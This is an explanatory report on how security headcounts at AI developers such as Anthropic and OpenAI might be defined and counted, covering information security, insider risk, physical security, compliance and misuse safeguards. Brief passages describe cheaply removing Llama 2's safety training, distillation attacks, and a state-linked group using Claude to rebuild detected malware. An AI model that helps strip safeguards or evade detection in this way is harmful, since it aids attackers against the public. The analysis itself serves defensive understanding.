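# Who counts as security staff at an AI developer

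## What a security headcount measures

A security headcount is the number of people who work on security at an organisation on a given date. At an AI developer (a company that trains large general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind), that number depends heavily on which jobs count as security work. Some people protect the company's networks, while others vet its staff, guard its buildings, or stop customers from using its models to do harm. A published figure may include all of these groups or only a few.

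Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the asset that draws the most attention. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's consent. In a 2024 report on securing weights, the research institute RAND called them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, an undated guide for people applying to its security teams, lists customer data and training datasets alongside the weights among the company's most critical assets. Unreleased research matters too, because a rival who learns how a developer trained a model may be able to repeat the work without stealing any weights. Computing clusters, the large groups of linked chips on which models train and run, are also assets.

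*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by Jeffrey, a former member of Anthropic's security team, lists many ways an intruder can get in: staff laptops, email and chat, code repositories, training machines, the interfaces that serve customers, and the outside software they all depend on. Some routes are cruder. In October 2026, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room.

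Outsiders care because a theft would harm more than the company. Jeffrey's research group took Llama 2, a model whose weights anyone could download, and removed its safety training for a few hundred dollars. A thief could do the same to a far more capable model. Investors have their own reasons to care. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic's stock-market filing that people using false identities have applied for jobs at the company and will probably continue to.

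Security is hard to see from outside. A developer has good reason not to publish its weak points, and a clean record proves little because, as Jeffrey pointed out, victims never detect most attacks by states. Staff numbers are easier to estimate, so people use them instead. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) judged AI companies by a rough estimate of how many people work on making AI safe, and suggested that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. That estimate covered safety staff, who are a different group from security staff, though a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

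### People, hours and dates

A headcount counts each person once, however many hours they work. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time, which several people can share. Two people who each work half the week on security are a headcount of two and one FTE.

In 2022, Jeffrey recalled, Anthropic's security team consisted of two people, both part-time. By early 2024 it had "a few dozen". If a few dozen means 36, the headcount grew eighteenfold. If the original two worked half-time and everyone later worked full-time, the full-time-equivalent figure grew thirty-six-fold. Both growth figures would be correct, so a reader can't tell which one is being reported unless the unit is stated.

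Company reports use both units. EFRAG's *Questions & Answers*, from the body that drafts the European Union's sustainability reporting standards, explains that companies may use either to break down their employees by contract type. Reports also differ in the time period they use. TX Group's *Number of employees*, a note in the media company's 2025 accounts, gives an average for the whole year, in full-time positions. A yearly average is close to a year-end count when a company's size is stable, which is rare among AI developers. If a developer's security staff grows steadily from 40 in January to 120 in December, the year-end figure is 120 and the yearly average is 80. Coolset's *How to interpret ESRS S1*, a vendor's guide to the EU workforce standard, reports that the November 2025 draft requires companies to state which method they used, but there is no such practice for security headcounts.

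Many figures are ratios, and then there are two numbers to check. The numerator is the number above the line and the denominator is the number below it. In a security share, the numerator is security staff and the denominator is all staff:

security share = security staff ÷ all staff

A security share can be wrong when the count of security staff and the total headcount have different dates. Revenue per employee can have the same problem. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, gave Anthropic's as $6.6 million, which is twelve months of revenue divided by the most recently reported headcount. The research group Epoch AI notes that in its own version of this ratio, the staff figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are older than the revenue figures. If a company is growing fast, an old headcount is too small, which makes the ratio too large. For example, if a company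 has 120 security staff in December and reported 2,000 employees the previous January, dividing the first number by the second gives a share of 6%. If the company has since grown to 4,000 people, the true share is 3%.

### Three ways to decide who is security staff

All of this assumes that someone has already decided whom to count. There are at least three criteria for doing so, and they compete.

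A security headcount can define security staff by any of three criteria. The first is the purpose of the work, meaning what harm it prevents and to whom. The second is the reporting line, under which a person is security staff if their chain of managers leads to the security chief. The third is job classification, by title or by skills. Standard lists of occupations sort workers this way, so it is the usual basis for comparing sectors.

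It can be unclear whether an engineer who builds login systems counts as security staff. When a researcher tries to open a file on a training cluster, the engineer's software checks who the researcher is and whether that person may see the file. But the engineer works in the infrastructure group and reports to its head.

An engineer who builds authentication systems outside the security department may or may not count as security staff, depending on the criterion. She counts by purpose, because a thief with a stolen password has to get past what she built. She doesn't count by reporting line, because no manager above her reports to the security chief. Under job classification, the result depends on whether the count uses titles or skills. A count by title leaves her out if she is a "software engineer", while a count by skills includes her because hers are in authentication and cryptographic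 keys.

At Anthropic, a team named Identity and Secrets is part of the security organisation. An engineer doing the same work on a team outside security would become security staff by reporting line if she moved there. Two developers could therefore have the same number of engineers doing the same tasks and report different security headcounts.

Counting staff by the purpose of their work comes closest to measuring what outsiders want to know, which is how much effort goes into preventing a theft, but it also takes the most judgement. A login system keeps intruders out, but it also lets a few thousand employees do their work, and a company would need some version of it even if nobody ever attacked. An engineer who works on that system might be spending half of their time on security, or all of it. Someone inside the company could make a fair estimate, but an outsider would have little basis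 for one.

Counting by reporting line needs no such judgement, because an organisation chart shows who reports to the security chief. But the count includes all of those people, whatever their work, and a reorganisation can change it even if everyone keeps doing the same job. Anthropic's guide lists "IT & Corporate" among its pillars. If that group contains people who set up laptops, a count by reporting line may include them and still miss the login engineer at another company.

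Outsiders can find job titles in advertisements and on professional networking sites, but a count based on titles depends on how each employer names its jobs. A search for the word "security" would find "Platform Security Engineer, Operating Systems", a role in the same guide, but miss a "systems engineer" who hardens the same operating system at another firm.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that a senior executive in charge of product development took over an internal effort to secure OpenAI's systems, and in August 2026 reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. This sharply increased OpenAI's security headcount if staff are counted by the purpose of their work, but may not have changed it if they are counted by reporting line or title.

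It is probably best to define groups by purpose and use reporting lines and titles as evidence of who belongs to them. This takes more work than reading an organisation chart, but it at least ties the headcount to something outsiders have a reason to care about.

### Whom the work protects

The work also differs in purpose. Some staff protect the company from attackers, as when an engineer stops an intruder from copying model weights. Others protect people outside the company from its product, as when an analyst closes the account of a customer who is using a model to write malware. That customer has not broken into anything at the AI developer, and the victim is someone else.

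The two kinds of work overlap. Stolen weights can end up harming the public, so the engineer who secures them also indirectly protects outsiders. A workable test is whether the work directly prevents unauthorised access to something the company holds or harmful use of something it offers.

Even this test is hard to apply to distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covered a warning by US agencies that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from American models in this way. Distillation harms the developer, as theft does, but the culprit gets access as a user, as in misuse, and the staff who catch it may be the ones who watch customer accounts for other abuses. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists its post on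 breaking up a distillation campaign under the label "Security". A company that gave the same job to its misuse team could just as reasonably label it something else.

Sorting the groups by whom they protect gives three counts, each containing the one before it. The narrow count covers only information security staff. The company-protection count adds everyone else who protects the company. The broad count adds the people who protect others from the company's models.

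| Group | What its people do | Narrow count | Company-protection count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | Protect systems, data and model weights from unauthorised access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insider risk | Prevent harm, deliberate or accidental, by people with legitimate access | No | Yes | Yes |
| Physical security | Protect offices, equipment and staff | No | Yes | Yes |
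| Security compliance | Show that security controls meet laws, standards and contracts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trust and safety | Set and enforce rules on what users may do with a product | No | No | Yes |
| Misuse safeguards | Run the classifiers, monitoring and investigations that stop people from using a model to cause serious harm | No | No | Yes |
| AI red teams | Attack or probe a model to find harmful behaviour or ways around its safeguards | No | No | Yes |

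The narrow count is the easiest to compare with a bank's or a software company's, but it leaves out people who would stand in a spy's way. In the case of the hidden recorder, the accused was an employee and the device was in a meeting room. AsiaOne, citing a court filing, reported that he also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' travel to Saudi Arabia. Such a case concerns insider-risk and physical security staff as much as network security staff. Developers have been hiring such people. Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, described turnstiles and screened-off areas at OpenAI, whose head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and "internal risk" recruits at Anthropic who watch its own staff. The company-protection count includes these security employees, whom the narrow count leaves out.

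The broad count avoids the dispute over distillation because it includes the staff who fight distillation, wherever the company puts them. But it also combines different kinds of work. A developer with millions of users may need many people to enforce its product rules, and so look strong on "security" even if only a small team guards its weights. The broad and narrow counts can therefore rank the same two developers in opposite order.

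### An input, and what it leaves out

However carefully security staff are defined, a headcount measures an input, the number of people a company has put to work. It doesn't measure the outcome, whether a competent attacker could still steal the weights. RAND's framework does this with five security levels, defined by the attackers a developer can keep out. In Jeffrey's summary, level 1 covers random attempts by individuals, and level 2 covers common opportunistic crime such as ransomware. Level 3 holds against well-resourced groups without state backing, level 4 against moderate efforts by states, and level 5 against high-priority efforts by the most capable states.

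In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Accounts of its story differ slightly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, places both companies at or just below level 3, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places them below it. By either account, neither company could reliably keep out skilled government hackers.

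In early 2024, Jeffrey guessed that most AI developers stood between levels 2 and 3. By then, Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-timers to a few dozen people, and the company planned to double it soon. The comparison with the reviews is loose, because they cover two companies and Jeffrey was making an informed guess about the whole industry. Still, a lot of hiring seems to have accompanied a modest move up the scale. The hiring may nevertheless have been useful, because the levels depend on what attackers can do. Attackers improve, and a growing company has more machines and employees to protect, so a team may have to expand just to stay at the same level.

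Design decisions also matter to security, but a staff count doesn't reflect them. Former OpenAI employees complained for years about one such decision to the employer of AsiaOne's sources.

OpenAI chose to keep most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could read the details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI responded that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories under strict controls, and that the shared one does not hold the model weights. Moving a project out of a shared repository may take a handful of engineers a few weeks, and it can protect that project better than adding many analysts to watch for intruders. Anthropic's Secure Frameworks team similarly builds shared components meant to rule out whole classes of vulnerability, so that other engineers don't need to become security experts.

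Money is also an input to security, but a headcount reflects only the money spent on staff. Jeffrey guessed that reaching level 5 might take about a third of an AI company's total budget. Any of that money spent on isolated hardware or outside research would add nobody to the security team.

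## Information security, insider risk, physical security and compliance

Information security, insider risk, physical security and security compliance protect an AI developer from people who want to steal from it or hurt its staff. These four functions don't always have separate managers. Databricks' *Jason Clinton*, a conference biography of Anthropic's deputy security chief, lists detection and response, compliance, physical security, security engineering and IT among the areas he guides. "Anthropic's security team" could therefore mean the people in the narrow count, everyone in the company-protection count, or all of those plus IT staff.

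The job titles of security leaders don't show who counts as security staff. When de la Garza, Knight and colleagues recorded *Securing the Black Box* (2024), a podcast on AI and security, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a chief information security officer (CISO), while Knight was OpenAI's "Head of Security". A CISO's staff may do much more than protect information, as Clinton's remit shows.

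### Information security

The candidate guide from Anthropic outlines in unusual detail how the company divides the work of protecting its systems, data and model weights. The guide's origin is somewhat uncertain because it names no author and is on a general web-hosting service instead of the company's own site.

Anthropic's job adverts support much of the guide. An advert for incident responders describes work that runs from external attacks to insider threats, and the guide has almost the same sentence. Anthropic's list of application security duties also matches the guide closely. The *Senior Software Security Engineer* advert lists the same four defences for the process of building software as the guide, in the same order. Either Anthropic wrote both texts or somebody assembled the guide from adverts. The guide probably describes the teams' work fairly, but the wording is too close for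 the adverts to count as independent confirmation.

The guide is less reliable as an organisation chart. It does not list the insider risk, physical security or security risk teams, although Anthropic has advertised jobs on all three. It names "Compliance" and "IT & Corporate" as pillars but does not describe either.

Before a piece of software is finished, application security staff go through its design and ask what an attacker would want from it and how they might get it. Security engineers call this threat modelling. Later, application security staff collect reports of flaws, rank them and help other engineers fix them. They also run the bug bounty, a programme that rewards outside hackers for reporting flaws.

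The amount of application security work depends on how much code the company writes. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that the company's AI model, Claude, writes about 80% of the code that goes into its products and systems. If Anthropic had kept the same ratio of application security engineers to software engineers, each application security engineer would now have eight times as much code to look after. Better tools may make up some of the difference, but keeping the ratio constant wouldn't ensure that the code gets the same level of scrutiny.

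Developer security protects the process that turns engineers' code into a running product. Most software includes packages written by outsiders, and an attacker who adds malicious code to one of them can reach a company's systems without attacking them directly. The team builds software on isolated machines, checks where each package came from, and attaches a digital signature to the finished program. Servers can then block any program without a valid signature.

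Infrastructure security protects the rented and company-owned machines on which the program runs. Its engineers divide the network into segments, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the others, and they control what traffic may leave. Controlling outgoing traffic matters a great deal at an AI developer because a large model's weights are an enormous file that a thief has to get out of the network.

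The Identity and Secrets team controls who has access to what. It issues the keys and certificates that people and programs use to prove who they are, and replaces them regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. It also provides the separate access needed by AI agents, which can carry out research tasks for hours without a person involved.

All of these protections depend on hardware security, because an attacker who alters a machine's firmware, the built-in code that starts it, can defeat protections that load later. The hardware engineers therefore set up machines to check each stage of start-up before running the next, and to give other machines cryptographic proof of what they have loaded. The guide also includes in this group an operating-systems engineer, who hardens the kernel, the core program that controls what every other program may do.

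Detection and response staff assume that some attackers will get past the company's other defenses. One team builds the systems that collect activity records from across the company and search them for signs of an intrusion. Another, called i3 (incidents, investigations and intelligence), works out what happened and contains the damage.

Information security overlaps with ordinary IT. Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026) describes a team that protects employees' laptops, phones and accounts. Its engineers decide which applications may run, install security updates, and automate changes to a person's access when they join, change roles or leave. Anthropic's job board lists the job under "Security", but at many companies an IT department does much of this work.

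Customer-facing work raises a similar problem. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* describes a team, listed under Security, that pursues both people who try to break into OpenAI's systems and people who misuse its models. OpenAI's abuse investigators belong to a separate group called Intelligence and Investigations, according to its *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)*. A threat investigator who works on both phishing attacks against staff and customers writing malware belongs in the narrow count for only part of their time, and an outsider can't tell how much.

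### Insider risk

Insider risk staff deal with harm caused by people who have legitimate access, such as an engineer who copies code before leaving for a rival, or an employee who sends a confidential file to the wrong person. Passwords and firewalls are less effective against these people because they are authorized to get past them.

Insider risk investigation combines computing and detective work. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator*, a job advert from August 2026, describes investigations that begin when software raises an alert, perhaps because someone has moved far more data than usual. The investigator checks the alert against records of file transfers and user behaviour. If the explanation isn't innocent, the investigator may interview the employee, working with the legal and human resources departments. Anthropic wants candidates with three to five years' experience of investigative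 interviews. A headcount that identifies security staff by technical skills could easily leave out someone whose main skill is interviewing.

The scope of the job has also changed. In September 2025, Anthropic described its Insider Risk Team as protecting intellectual property and trade secrets, and wanted an investigator who could examine hardware for evidence. By spring 2026, it gave a broader list of assets that included its people and data. The duties in the August advert also include assessing outside threats to employees, which isn't insider risk under the usual definition. If the team grew over that year, these wider duties may explain some of the growth.

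Lin (2026), in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*, describes a case that would be hard to assign to either insider risk or physical security. In April 2026, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false identity allegedly posted threats to harm employees' children. Police took no one into custody. Checking applicants' identities is insider-risk work, because an impostor who was hired would become an insider. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have hired this man, and physical security normally handles threats of violence.

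#### One job, several teams

Insider-risk staff are especially hard to count because several teams share the work. Anthropic's guide assigns insider threats to i3, the incident response team, and doesn't mention a dedicated insider-risk group. However, the company's job adverts show that it has one, which works closely with detection and response. The physical security team also tracks insider risk as one of many threats to the company.

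A hypothetical developer has ten incident responders, who each spend a fifth of their time on insider cases, and a dedicated insider-risk team of six. Counting only the dedicated team gives six people and misses the responders' work, which amounts to two full-time equivalents. Counting everyone who works on insider threats gives sixteen, but adding that figure to an information security total that already includes the responders counts ten people twice.

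| Method | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated insider-risk staff | 6 people | Misses the responders' share of the work |
| Everyone who works on insider threats | 16 people | Overlaps with information security by 10 people |
| Working time spent on insider threats | 8 FTE | Requires records or estimates of each person's time |
| Each person in one group, by main duty | 6 people in insider risk, 10 in information security | Understates insider-risk work but gives a correct total of 16 |

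A headcount works best when each person is counted in one group, by main duty. The total is then right even if the division between groups is rough. A developer that wants to show how much effort it puts into insider risk could also report the full-time-equivalent figure.

OpenAI also appears to split insider-risk work between teams. Its *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* is an engineering job under Security. Its *Insider Risk Investigator*, according to an advert reposted by a jobs site, belongs to a "Corporate Security" team that looks after company assets, people and places. OpenAI linked the investigator's job to a commitment it had made to the White House. The adverts may come from different years, so OpenAI could have reorganised between them rather than run two groups at once.

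Anthropic and OpenAI also use the name "Corporate Security" for different jobs. At Anthropic it refers to engineers who protect laptops and accounts, while at OpenAI it refers to a team that protects people and places and investigates insiders. A researcher who matched teams by name would compare Anthropic's information security staff with an OpenAI group that mostly falls outside the narrow count.

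### Physical security

Anthropic's Global Safety, Intelligence and Security team protects the company's people and buildings. Anthropic's *Head of Protective Services* places that team inside the security department, so a count of security staff by reporting line would include it.

Guards are the most visible part of physical security. In April 2026, according to Lin, a man followed an employee who had swiped a badge through the door of Anthropic's San Francisco office. The man told a guard in the lobby that a top executive was going to be killed. A door that admits one person per badge might have kept him out.

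Executive protection is a separate speciality, with its own staff and budget. The head of protective services assesses the risks of each trip or event, coordinates the company's protection staff and supervises an outside contractor. Lin reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $2.75 million on protecting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and $1.29 million on protecting its president, Daniela Amodei. Its board had decided that year that they and their families needed more protection.

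We can't work out the number of bodyguards from those sums. If each cost $250,000 a year, $4 million would pay for sixteen, but the money also went on home surveillance and cars with drivers, and some of it presumably went to the contractor, whose staff Anthropic doesn't employ. There is no published figure for 2024, so the growth in spending is also unknown.

Comparisons with other companies are just as unreliable. Meta, which also develops AI models, reported about $22.5 million in security costs for Mark Zuckerberg in 2025, more than eight times what Anthropic spent on Dario Amodei. That included a $14 million allowance for additional protection for him and his family, and any guards he hired with it might not appear in Meta's headcount. We can also infer almost nothing about how well a company protects its model weights from what it spends on protecting its chief executive.

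Much of the team's work is desk work. Anthropic's *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* describes analysts who follow wars, crime, terrorism, activism and spying by foreign governments, then brief the people who plan travel and respond to crises. The wider team also covers event security, investigations, and environmental health and safety. Health and safety staff protect employees mostly from accidents rather than attackers, so a strict count of security staff would leave them out.

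In a 2026 article for the *Prospect*, Boguslaw objects that some of this work amounts to surveillance of people who oppose AI. He describes how Anthropic's security operations centre learned from a contractor's alert service that a protest would start earlier than planned, which gave staff about an hour to change an executive's route and send the executive in through a hotel's service entrance. The company also keeps records on "persons of interest" to notice when someone's behaviour is becoming more threatening. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment.

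He has a point about the job descriptions, which list activism next to terrorism and crime. But some of the threats in Lin's account were specific and violent, and protection teams normally help executives avoid crowds. The analysts belong in the company-protection count whether or not the monitoring is justified, because their purpose is to protect staff. A security headcount may therefore include analysts who watch for protests, so it is an imperfect measure of how hard it is to steal a model.

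Searches for hidden devices fall between physical and information security. NBC Miami's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to sweeping its offices for such devices. Specialists use detection equipment to search rooms for microphones and cameras, protecting information from devices like the recorder allegedly hidden in OpenAI's conference room. Given that purpose, a full-time sweeper could reasonably go into the narrow count, though most companies would probably group that person with the guards.

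The guide lists Google's and Amazon's cloud services among the technology Anthropic uses, and those companies are mainly responsible for guarding their data centres. A developer that rents its computers can therefore employ few physical security staff and still keep its weights in well-guarded buildings. If it built its own sites, it would need more guards for the same protection. Anthropic's hardware engineers can also check remotely whether someone has tampered with a machine's firmware, which replaces some on-site work.

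### Security compliance

Compliance staff show customers, regulators and business partners that a company's security meets certain standards. Two common ones are SOC 2, under which an independent auditor reports on how a company protects its customers' data, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

A company may be required, for example, to remove people's access when they leave. A compliance specialist finds out which system removes the access, gathers records of recent leavers, and shows an auditor whether the removals happened on time. If some were late, the specialist records the gap and presses the responsible team to fix it. The specialist doesn't normally build or operate the system.

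The company-protection count includes security compliance. The argument for including it is that an audit can uncover weaknesses that busy engineers have missed. There is also a fair argument for leaving it out of any security headcount, since a certificate doesn't stop an intruder and companies often want one because customers won't buy without it. In *Staff+ Security Engineer, Risk Engineering*, Anthropic prefers candidates who know "what compliance does and does not buy you". Anyone who wants to measure resistance to theft alone has good reason to subtract compliance from the count.

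The department's other duties are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Security GRC Specialist* (governance, risk and compliance) puts the compliance team in the security department, but the team's work extends well past security. The specialist also helps the company earn privacy certifications and writes policies on privacy and AI safety. Anthropic also credits its compliance team with work towards certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. Privacy law governs how a company may use personal data, even when no unauthorised person sees it. AI management standards cover matters such as how a company assesses the effects of its models.

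If a compliance team has eight people who each spend half their time on security compliance and half on privacy and AI safety, its headcount is eight, but its security work amounts to four full-time equivalents. Reporting all eight as security staff would overstate that work by four full-time equivalents, and leaving them all out because they have other duties would understate it by the same amount.

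Anthropic's Security Risk team probably belongs under information security, although some companies have a single team for governance, risk and compliance (GRC). Anthropic's risk engineers examine technical systems, estimate how likely and how serious a failure would be, and help decide what to fix first. The company asks for at least eight years of experience in software or security engineering. Risk engineers work to reduce the chance of a breach, whereas compliance staff mainly show outsiders that the company has controls in place.

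### Four jobs at the edges

The table below applies the purpose criterion to four jobs that are hard to classify, assigning each person by main duty.

| Job | Narrow count | Company-protection count | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop administrator | Sometimes | Sometimes | Whether the job is mainly to control access or to keep laptops working |
| Operating-system engineer | Sometimes | Sometimes | Whether the job is mainly to harden the system or to make it fast and reliable |
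| Export-control lawyer | No | No | The lawyer keeps the company within the law, and does not test or operate security controls |
| Office guard | No | Yes, if the developer employs the guard | Who pays the guard |

A laptop administrator who hands out machines, replaces broken screens and resets passwords works in IT, while one who writes the rules that stop unknown software from running works in information security. Many administrators do both, and their employer would have to estimate which takes more time. Counting by reporting line avoids the estimate, but at Anthropic, where the deputy CISO's responsibilities include IT, it might include both administrators as security staff.

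One way to classify an operating-system engineer is to ask how much of the job would remain if there were no attackers. The engineer in Anthropic's guide, who limits what programs can do and encrypts disks, would have very little left to do, while an engineer who adjusts the same operating system so that models train faster would be as busy as before. The second engineer may also install security updates now and then, and those updates may prevent more break-ins than some full-time security work. One limitation of assigning people by main duty is that the headcount leaves out this contribution.

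An export-control lawyer advises on laws that restrict which technology a company may send abroad or share with foreign nationals. This advice can serve national security, since it might keep a powerful chip or a set of model weights from a rival government. But the lawyer doesn't count as security staff, because the job is to keep the company within the law rather than to stop intruders. If the company has to block access from certain countries, the engineer who sets up the block is information security staff. NIST 800-171, a standard that appears in Anthropic's compliance advert, sets out how government contractors must protect sensitive federal information, some of which may fall under export controls. A compliance specialist who prepares for an audit against that standard counts as security staff, even though the subject overlaps with the lawyer's.

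The office guard has the clearest purpose of the four but may be missing from every published figure. *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the guards at Anthropic's San Francisco offices work for a contractor, Allied Universal, so they are not part of Anthropic's headcount. If Anthropic hired them directly, its company-protection count would rise, but the change alone would not make its offices safer.

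Moving someone from information security to physical security or compliance changes the narrow count but not the company-protection count. Moving someone between security and IT, the legal department or a contractor changes both. The company-protection count therefore depends less on how a developer organizes its security department, but compiling it requires more information.

### What is known about team sizes

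Developers say very little about the size of their security teams, though they say a good deal about what the teams do. The most direct public statement of size appears to come from Jeffrey's February 2024 talk, in which he said Anthropic's team had reached "a few dozen". That figure is now old, and he was speaking as an outsider, having left the company in 2022. He added a note to the published version saying so.

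His figure still allows a rough estimate of security's share of staff. The Information put Anthropic's total headcount at 300, apparently in late 2023, up from 85 at the start of that year. If "a few dozen" means 24 to 48, security staff made up 8% to 16% of the company. The true share was probably a little lower, because Anthropic was growing quickly and would have had more than 300 employees by February. With 400 employees, the range would be 6% to 12%.

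It is also unclear which groups the few dozen included. Jeffrey mentioned that Clinton led the team. If Clinton's responsibilities were already as broad as they are in his later biography, the figure may have covered compliance staff, physical security and even IT. If, hypothetically, 36 people reported to him and 12 of them worked in those areas, the narrow count would be 24, a third less than the number a reader would take from the talk. This uncertainty makes Anthropic's share in 2024 a poor benchmark for other companies.

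Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a total for its security staff in 2025 or 2026. In spring 2025, Anthropic confirmed that it had built an in-house security team, NBC Miami reported. When Anthropic hired Vitaly Gudanets from Netflix as CISO, with Clinton as his deputy, The Stack noted that the company was recruiting for many security roles, including in incident response and cloud security. In a February 2026 advert for a head of security risk, Anthropic described the new manager's group as "a small team". That could mean three people or ten, and the group is one sub-team in a much larger department.

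The number of job adverts doesn't show how many security staff a company already has. A company can use one advert to fill several positions, or several adverts to fill one. Anthropic advertised an insider-risk job in San Francisco, New York and Seattle in spring 2026, and in Boston, New York and Washington in August. The adverts could have been for one vacancy that stayed open or for half a dozen new investigators. A company that loses many employees will also advertise more than a stable company of the same size.

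Job adverts are better evidence that a team exists, and sometimes they indicate its minimum size. The threat intelligence lead Anthropic advertised for in June 2026 would manage "analysts and contractors from day one", so the physical security team presumably already had at least two analysts and some outside help. An outsider who collected enough statements like this could work out a minimum size for the whole department, but it would probably be far below the real number.

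## Trust and safety and misuse safeguards

Trust and safety staff and misuse safeguards staff, whom only the broad count includes, deal mainly with an AI developer's customers.

Trust and safety staff write the rules on what users may do with a product, then warn, restrict or ban people who break them. Misuse safeguards staff try to stop people from using a model to cause serious harm, such as by launching a cyberattack or building a biological weapon. They build classifiers, which are programs that check conversations for signs of a particular danger. They also monitor traffic, investigate suspicious users and close accounts.

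Trust and safety and misuse safeguards teams both close accounts, but they differ roughly in how serious the harms they handle are. Trust and safety deals with a user who has a chatbot write bullying messages to a classmate, while misuse safeguards deals with one who wants its help with nerve gas. Fraud can fall to either group. A fake refund claim is petty, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of more than 20 dating apps on which Claude, playing invented people, sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Three-quarters of the profiles that users swiped through were AI personas. Either group could reasonably take that case, so any split between them in a headcount is approximate.

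### Who does the work at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic puts trust and safety and misuse safeguards in one department, which its job board labels "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)", so counting staff by reporting line can't separate the two.

Some of the department's work has nothing to do with attackers. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Safeguards staff write the company's usage policy and bring in outside specialists, in subjects such as terrorism and mental health, to test how the model responds to difficult requests. Before the 2024 US election, one of these tests examined when Claude might give out-of-date information. Anthropic then added a banner that directed people with questions about voting to a reliable source. Out-of-date information could harm voters, for example by sending them to the polls on the wrong day, without anyone misusing the model.

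Other work starts with classifiers. Anthropic runs several at once during a conversation, each a version of Claude that looks for one type of violation. If a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a few cases, stop the answer. Staff then look for a pattern across the account and may warn the user or close the account. Some misuse can't be seen in any single conversation, such as a propaganda campaign run one harmless-looking post at a time. To find it, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and examines the summaries for signs of misuse across the account.

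The jobs call for people with very different skills. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) is for someone who reviews suspicious accounts and already knows about offensive hacking techniques, malware or software flaws. Anthropic's *Safeguards Analyst, Human Exploitation & Abuse* covers trafficking, sextortion, bullying and harassment. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards* is for someone who builds the monitoring systems that bring cases to the analysts. By job classification, the cyber harm analyst could count as information security staff, the exploitation and abuse analyst clearly could not, and the engineer would count as a software engineer.

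Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) found 32 open jobs at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse, in areas from explosives and nuclear weapons to scams. The company told Axios that it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety. That isn't a headcount for its Safeguards organisation, because "safety" at an AI developer usually includes researchers who study how models behave, whether or not anyone is misusing them. When Anthropic announced its Safeguards Research Team, which works on protections against misuse and on AI red teaming, it named all ten members but gave no figure for the broader Safeguards organisation that the team works with.

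OpenAI divides the work between departments, and its Intelligence and Investigations group looks for misuse of the company's products. OpenAI's job listing *Technical Abuse Investigator* is for someone who investigates cases and writes software that helps colleagues track abuse across far more accounts than they could check by hand. *Abuse Investigator* covers violence and terrorism. Candidates need at least twelve years' experience with dangerous people, which may come from policing, psychology or social work, and they take on-call shifts because some cases involve an immediate threat to life. Another version of the job covers users who try to develop or deliver biological or chemical threats.

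The threat investigators who pursue both intruders and misusers are in OpenAI's Security department, but they work closely with the Safety Systems, Product Policy and Integrity groups outside it. A job board run by Kodex listed OpenAI's advert for the job under "Investigations" but kept "Security" as the team name. A researcher who sorted jobs by the board's categories would put this one with the abuse investigators.

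A comparison of the two companies' security departments would be uneven. At OpenAI, some of the people who investigate hackers' use of the models report to the security department. At Anthropic, the analysts who do similar work are in Safeguards, so a count of the security department would miss them.

### Whether they are security staff

The argument for counting these people as security staff is that many of them face the same opponents as the security team. In 2026, Anthropic's threat intelligence staff, who study the worst misuse of its models, described a group whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. The group used Claude to monitor whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware when they had. It targeted more than 20 organisations, many connected with Ukraine, and stole the designs of a vision system for drones. Such a group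 might well want model weights too, and an analyst who has spent months learning its habits would be useful to the people defending the company's network.

Investigating misuse and investigating intrusions also involve similar methods. Threat intelligence on users means linking accounts, internet addresses and tools to one group, working out who is behind it, and warning others. An analyst who studies a company's own intruders does much the same with different records. OpenAI wants its threat investigators to have a background in threat intelligence, incident response or offensive security, and asks them to use their findings to improve detection and enforcement across the company. If one person can do both jobs with the same tools, it seems arbitrary to count only the time spent on intruders as security work.

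The argument against is that these safeguards give little protection after a theft. Classifiers run on the developer's computers, alongside the model. *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a hiring post for the Safeguards team, describes classifiers and probes that check every conversation with the company's Opus models. A thief who copied the weights would run the model on other machines, where there would be no classifiers, no analysts reading alerts and no account to close. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests might still slow the thief down, but Jeffrey's work on Llama 2 showed that this training can be cheap to remove.

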